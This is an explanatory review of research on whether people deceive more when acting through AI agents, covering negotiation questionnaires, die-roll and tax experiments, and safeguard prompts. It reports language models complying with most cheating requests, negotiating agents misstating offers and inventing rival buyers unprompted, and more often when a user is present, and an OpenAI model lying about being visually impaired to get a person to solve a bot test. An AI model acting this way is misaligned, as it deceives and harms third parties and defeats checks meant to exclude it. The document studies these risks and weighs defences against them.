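*Decoding Negotiation Dynamics* (Jahan and Mell, 2025) examined actual lies by 82 people who believed they faced either a human or an AI. Their belief made no significant difference to whether they lied (p = .597). Of those who chose not to share their webcam, 39 percent lied, compared with 17 percent of those who shared it. Because participants chose whether to share, people who planned to lie may have preferred to stay hidden. The difference therefore may not mean that people would lie more through an agent, even though an agent hides them at least as thoroughly as a switched-off camera.

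The best evidence that delegation encourages actual lies comes from Gawn and Innes's experiments, which were not about machines. In studies by Mell and colleagues, people also felt somewhat freer to authorise an agent to deceive, at least when the question was hypothetical.

Mell and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the earlier finding that people who program agents are fairer, and suggest that differences in the instructions may explain the conflict. De Melo's responders had to state their reaction to every possible offer, which may have drawn their attention to fairness. The ANTI asks for general permissions, which may be easier to rationalise. Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving the same participants both kinds of instruction.

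But the two findings may not conflict, because people can use deception to reach a fair division. A seller who wants an even split may still hide her bottom line or feign disappointment to avoid getting less. In de Melo's phone negotiation, people who programmed agents held out for more than people who bargained directly, and someone determined to hold out might well authorise a bluff.

### Should an agent deceive as much as its principal wants?

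Mell and colleagues advise designers to account for how people's preferred tactics change with experience. They warn that people care about their agent's methods as well as its results, and that ignoring this could leave users dissatisfied. Young took the advice to mean that bots should become more deceptive after a tough negotiation, which goes further than the article does. In the press release, Mell said that "we certainly don't want people to be less ethical" and that studying devious agents can help people to resist them. But the article doesn't specify where a designer should refuse to follow the user.

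The obvious objection is that the user's satisfaction does not justify the deception to the person being deceived. In Study 3, the tough agents had told no lies, and participants were reprogramming their own agents to negotiate with other people. An agent that followed its user's mood would therefore punish a stranger for someone else's hard but honest bargaining.

One possible defence is that negotiators expect some deception, as some professional negotiators and ethicists argue. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* uses negotiation cases to develop an ethical framework, and its answer depends partly on such expectations, including cultural ones. This defence is weaker for agents while people have no settled expectations about whether a machine will bluff. It also justifies hiding a bottom line better than it justifies denying a true fact, but the ANTI's combined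 score does not distinguish between the two.

Designers could also use the results to encourage honesty. The statistically stronger of Study 3's two findings is that endorsement of deception fell after a fair negotiation, so practice against a fair agent might lead people to give more honest instructions. Mell and colleagues recognise that agents can influence people in this way and that designers could exploit it.

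All of this assumes that an agent deceives only when its principal permits it. The scripted agents of 2018 followed instructions, but language models are less predictable, and companies have begun to try them as negotiators. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, for example, Claude agents bargained on behalf of employees in a week-long office marketplace.

In the simulated game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 44 percent of agents' statements about their next move were false when they had no permission to lie, and 65 percent were false when they did. Permission clearly contributed to the false statements but did not account for all of them, and some may have reflected changes of plan rather than lies.

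In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared language-model agents that negotiated from written instructions with agents that could consult a simulated user. Across 11,200 runs, the simulated user's presence roughly doubled the rate of misconduct towards counterparts, such as misstating an offer or inventing rival buyers. It persisted even when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and it was unrelated to how much the agents earned. A principal could refuse every deceptive tactic on the ANTI, and an agent like these might still mislead the counterpart.

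## The power to harm: the 2022 argument, later tests and the design of AI assistants

By 2020 Gratch had published two sets of results that are hard to reconcile. People who programmed agents made fairer offers and cooperated more, but they also endorsed somewhat more deception for an agent than for themselves. In *The power to harm*, Gratch and Fast (2022) drew the more worrying conclusion that AI assistants could make unethical behaviour easier. Nathanael Fast studies the psychology of power, and their article adds the topic of power to the earlier work.

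### Four premises and their support

The argument starts from the fact that AI assistants now interview, hire and evaluate workers, set their pay and negotiate deals, all of which directly affect other people. This premise is about AI itself and is the easiest to accept. Gratch (2021), in *The Promise and Peril of Automated Negotiators*, had already described programs that negotiate with people by chat or speech, detect novices' common mistakes, and use models of human thinking to influence the outcome. The article discusses their use in research, teaching and practice. A program that can correct a novice's mistakes in a classroom could also exploit them in a sale.

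Users can also tell an AI assistant how to do a task, which Gratch and Fast describe as "dictating the ethical values that govern the assistant's behavior". The negotiating-tactics questionnaire by Mell and colleagues is a simple working example. How much users can dictate depends on the developer, who may train the assistant to refuse.

Gratch and Fast then describe AI as offering new ways of both exercising and experiencing power. Someone who would once have needed staff to screen applicants or negotiate a contract can now direct an assistant to do it, so the claim about exercising power follows fairly directly from what assistants can do. The claim that users will also feel powerful, and behave as powerful people do, rests on an analogy with research on power over other people.

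Fast and Schroeder (2020), in *Power and decision making*, had reviewed that research. People with power focus more on their goals and are more likely to act as they think their social role requires. Fast and Schroeder suggested that people might feel powerful when they direct a digital assistant that seems like a low-power human, but they were unsure whether this would have the same psychological effects as power over people.

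*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* discusses Reeves and Nass's theory that people interact with computers much as they interact with one another. The theory would support the analogy, because giving orders to an assistant might then feel like giving orders to a subordinate. According to the article, however, it is unclear whether people's behaviour towards assistants affects how they treat other people. The power premise needs such a link, because the assistant obeys the orders while an applicant or a counterpart suffers the harm.

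The last premise is that an assistant could bypass the social and regulatory checks on unethical conduct. Gratch and Fast rely on organisational research showing that people who act through other people are less benevolent towards those affected, receive less blame for ethical lapses and expect less retribution, while believing they are acting ethically. These findings may not all carry over to machines. In the ultimatum experiments by de Melo and colleagues, responders accepted unfair offers from agents and from humans at about the same rate, so using a machine did not protect an unfair proposer from rejection, though proposers might still expect it to.

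Besides arguing by analogy, Gratch and Fast review studies in which people act through AI agents across a range of social tasks. They conclude that people "may" behave less ethically and be more willing to deceive. The wording is cautious, and the evidence from Gratch's own laboratory would not justify a much stronger claim.

### Gratch's 2023 statement

Gratch (2023) was less cautious in *How AI Will Change the Workplace*. He wrote that, in his research, people were readier to have an AI assistant deceive others and manipulate their emotions in order to get unfair deals. He contrasted this with face-to-face negotiation, where most people follow norms of fairness and politeness and feel guilty about taking advantage of a partner.

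The two studies by Mell and colleagues that compared programming an agent with negotiating directly give some support to the claim about deception. The claim about emotional manipulation is less certain, because the studies' combined deception score does not show whether feigned anger contributed to the difference. The studies do not support the claim about unfair deals, because the negotiations were imaginary and produced no deals to assess.

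Gratch was also describing people who use AI "to craft responses and strategies", which is closer to taking advice than to sending an agent. The statement leaves out the experiments in which he had found that agents made people fairer.

dblp's *Jonathan Gratch* lists a 2025 study of salary disputes by Gratch, James Hale and Peter Kim, according to which "provably fair" algorithms may perpetuate racial and gender bias. If so, an AI system could treat people unfairly even if no user asked it to.

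### The die-roll experiments

A stronger test of the 2022 argument has to measure real dishonesty and compare different ways of instructing a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) does both. It covers 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025).

Most of the experiments used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

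In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways. Study 2 had 801 participants and let those in the machine conditions choose whether to delegate, and about half of them did. Honesty rates were almost the same in both studies.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Honest (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
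| In person | Report each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | State which number the machine should report for each possible roll | 75% |
| Training examples | Choose one of three datasets, which were honest, partly inflated or all sixes | 50% |
| Broad goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how easily people can avoid admitting to themselves that they are cheating. Someone who writes rules has to specify the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the roll is 1, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work out what to report. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, describes delegation as a buffer that lowers people's sense of moral accountability. This interpretation is reasonable, but when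 the team asked participants about their moral emotions, they found no clear pattern in the answers.

The broad goal probably did encourage cheating, but the drop in honesty from 75 to 15 percent may exaggerate how much. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would have been counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Participants who picked the setting next to "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheats, although they may have meant little by it. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

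### Why the form of instruction matters

In 2022, Gratch and Fast emphasised that users can tell an assistant how to behave. In the die-roll experiments, however, people cheated most when they gave the machine only a goal and did not say how it should behave. A user who asks for the best possible deal and does not inquire further may therefore be more dangerous than one who has to spell out the assistant's conduct.

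Explicit rules don't guarantee good behaviour, though. In de Melo's ultimatum experiments, people who stated a response to every possible offer became stricter about fairness. Köbis and colleagues did not anticipate that die-roll participants who wrote a rule for every possible roll would be less honest than those who reported in person. One possible reason for the difference is that de Melo's participants believed they were dealing with another person, whereas a false report of a die roll costs only the researchers. How much the machine contributed is also unclear, because no group in the first two studies wrote the same rules without one. De Melo and colleagues had included such a group, and it behaved just like the group with agents.

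Today's assistants mostly take instructions in ordinary language, which can be as precise as a rule or as vague as a setting on a dial. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls for them. Participants classified about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating, similar to the rate with explicit rules, while independent raters classified 40 percent that way. The researchers found no significant difference between the instructions for machines and those for humans (p = .12).

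A further study replaced the dice with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their income, and 35 percent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. People who instructed a machine intended it to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, slightly but significantly less than the 85.0 percent for people who instructed a human (p = .001). People mostly seem to ask of a machine roughly what they would ask of another person, so Gratch and Fast had some justification for drawing on research about human intermediaries.

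### Machines that do as they are told

Humans and machines differed far more in how they responded to the requests. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions in the die-roll task and 869 in the tax task, and gave the same instructions to language models. Human delegates complied with roughly 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied with about 95 percent in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. The difference remained when machines received the instructions written for humans and humans received those written for machines.

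This is better evidence for the last premise of the 2022 argument than the analogy with human intermediaries. An employee who is told to lie may refuse, and a compliant machine removes that social check. At these rates, replacing people with machines would increase successful requests for full cheating by at least half, even if nobody made more requests. However, the human delegates were strangers doing a short online task, and employees who fear for their jobs might refuse less often.

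The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The tests of safeguards are more useful because they compare different kinds. Köbis and colleagues wrote three warnings and put each either in the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system level) or at the end of the user's request. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The second stated that misreporting the roll is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting under any circumstances.

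The prohibition worked best, especially at the end of the user's request. In the die-roll task, it was the only safeguard that usually stopped GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from complying, whereas the older GPT-4 responded to all six safeguards. In the tax task, the milder warnings also produced mostly honest behaviour when they came after the user's request, except with Llama.

According to Scientific American, the team got the general reminder by asking ChatGPT to summarise AI companies' ethics statements. "[Companies'] own language was not able to deter unethical requests," Rahwan told the magazine. That is a little unfair to the companies, because putting a one-sentence summary in a prompt is a much weaker intervention than training a model on the full principles.

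### Evidence from outside the laboratory, and from 2026

Köbis and colleagues mention several real cases that resemble the broad-goal condition. A ride-sharing algorithm set to maximise profit prompted drivers to relocate to create surge pricing artificially. A rent-setting program marketed as driving "every possible opportunity to increase price" fixed prices unlawfully. A tool that wrote consumer reviews invented specific claims from vague guidance, and authorities penalised it for this. These cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The penalty for the review tool also suggests that bypassing a check may be temporary.

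Messick, Bass and colleagues (2026), in *Motivational and psychological variables related to unethical uses of artificial intelligence*, surveyed AI users about their conduct in several areas of life. People who reported potentially unethical uses in one area, such as academic work, tended to report them in others. This could mean that some people are more willing to misuse AI in general. The 2022 argument depends on whether those people would have behaved better without AI, which a survey of this kind cannot show.

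The theoretical paper *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws on the die-roll results to predict that dishonest behaviour will most likely increase as agents spread, because developers design AI systems to please their users. The prediction is based on existing experiments, and the paper adds no new test of delegation. It calls for research on mechanisms that designers could build into agents or use to control them while they operate.

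### Instructions and reminders

Gratch and Fast end by discussing when their argument applies and suggesting directions for research. Köbis and colleagues advise designers more directly, recommending that they avoid interfaces that let users claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

One way to do this is to require explicit instructions on ethically important points. A negotiating assistant could ask whether it may misstate a competing offer, instead of inferring the answer from a request to get the best price. The die-roll results support this, since participants were far more honest when they gave rules than when they gave a goal. But a quarter of those who wrote rules still cheated, and Mell and colleagues found that people accepted slightly more deception from an agent when asked about each tactic by name. A question about lying could also suggest the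 idea, or become a list of lies for the user to approve. Frequent questions would also reduce the amount of work the assistant saves.

People may want some of this control anyway. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students who used a general-purpose AI agent, describes "delegation regret", in which an agent completes a task correctly but takes actions that the user never meant to authorise. The students' trust dropped most when those actions were irreversible and visible to others. The study proposes displaying the limits of an agent's authority, making side effects visible, and clearly separating advice from action. An assistant could therefore check with the user only before sending messages and offers that it cannot take back.

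Another option is to leave the task with the user. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 percent of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future, and Köbis and colleagues suggest making that the default. This option is easy to offer, but the user loses the assistant's help, and people may prefer to delegate a task that takes hours.

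Reminding users of the person affected has weaker support. De Melo and colleagues recommended something similar without testing it, and the warnings in the die-roll study went to the models, not to the people instructing them. In an experiment described in VentureBeat's *AI can persuade people to make ethically questionable decisions, study finds*, advice from an AI to be honest did not change people's behaviour, which gives some reason for doubt. A short description of the counterpart might do more than moral advice and would be easy to try, though users will probably learn to ignore a message that appears every time.

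### Refusing harmful requests

A refusal does not depend on the user's conscience, so it is the most direct replacement for the human delegate who says no. But deciding what to refuse is difficult. The safeguard that worked best for Köbis and colleagues named the exact form of dishonesty, and they point out that writing such prohibitions case by case is hard to scale. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* raises a similar concern, that safeguards based on an agent's training may fail in novel situations. It gives the example of an OpenAI model that faced a test meant to exclude bots and persuaded a person to solve it by claiming to be visually impaired. Nobody had asked the model to lie, so screening only users' requests would have missed the lie.

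OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is one current attempt to set limits. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and explained the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Models should treat users' instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. These boundaries limit what a user can have a model do to a third party. The document's five main values are harm minimisation, honesty, faithfulness to human intent, human agency and care.

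This approach relies more on judgement than on a list of prohibited acts, because OpenAI thinks capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In the die-roll results, general principles deterred the models less than specific bans, which is a reason to check whether the approach works. The results don't refute it, because OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models during training why the principles matter. A useful test would check whether a model that has learned the general values refuses to invent a rival bidder when its user asks for the highest price.

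Strict limits also have drawbacks. A model that does not hide its user's bottom line would negotiate poorly, and few people would consider hiding it wrong. Users may also switch to less strict models. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose a delegate based on its past die-roll reports, participants preferred dishonest delegates and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

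*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which people choose AI agents to act for them to identify a slower problem. Moral AI changes which actions are possible and what people earn from them. In some cases it increases cooperation at first but then makes cooperative preferences less common, which eventually reduces demand for moral AI. The result is theoretical, and the model leaves out the psychological effects of delegation that Köbis and Gratch study, but it suggests that developers should not judge a safeguard only by its immediate effect on behaviour. Limits that applied to all developers would at least stop users from switching to a less restricted assistant.

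### Disclosure and responsibility

Disclosure could mean telling the counterpart that a machine is involved, or whose machine it is and what it has permission to do. Disclosing only that a machine is involved may achieve little. In the experiment that VentureBeat described, people followed AI advice to lie for profit even when they knew it came from an algorithm. But the people who knew were the ones lying, and a counterpart who knows about an agent could at least be more careful. Disclosure can also hurt an honest principal, since de Melo's participants offered less to agents than to humans.

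Naming the principal would do more to restore blame and the fear of retribution, the two checks that Gratch and Fast expect delegation to weaken. Records could also help, since delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than instructing a colleague. Publishing a user's full instructions in a negotiation would go too far, because it would reveal the lowest price the user would accept. An independent body could instead examine the instructions after a complaint.

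An opinion piece in Undark (2026) argues that people must remain answerable because an AI agent cannot be punished or repair the damage it causes. It proposes an "authority envelope" that sets out what an agent may do, to whom and where. The envelope would make it easier to hold users responsible for what they permitted. It would also show when an agent had exceeded its permission, in which case the developer may be more to blame than the user.

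Whether the user or the developer is liable matters because language-model agents sometimes mislead counterparts without being told to, as Pan and colleagues found in simulated negotiations. Developers have less reason to prevent such behaviour if only users are liable, but if only developers are liable, a user can set a profitable goal and avoid asking how the agent will reach it. None of the experiments by Gratch's group or by Köbis and colleagues varied who would be liable for an agent's misconduct, so it is still unknown how much liability would change the instructions people give.
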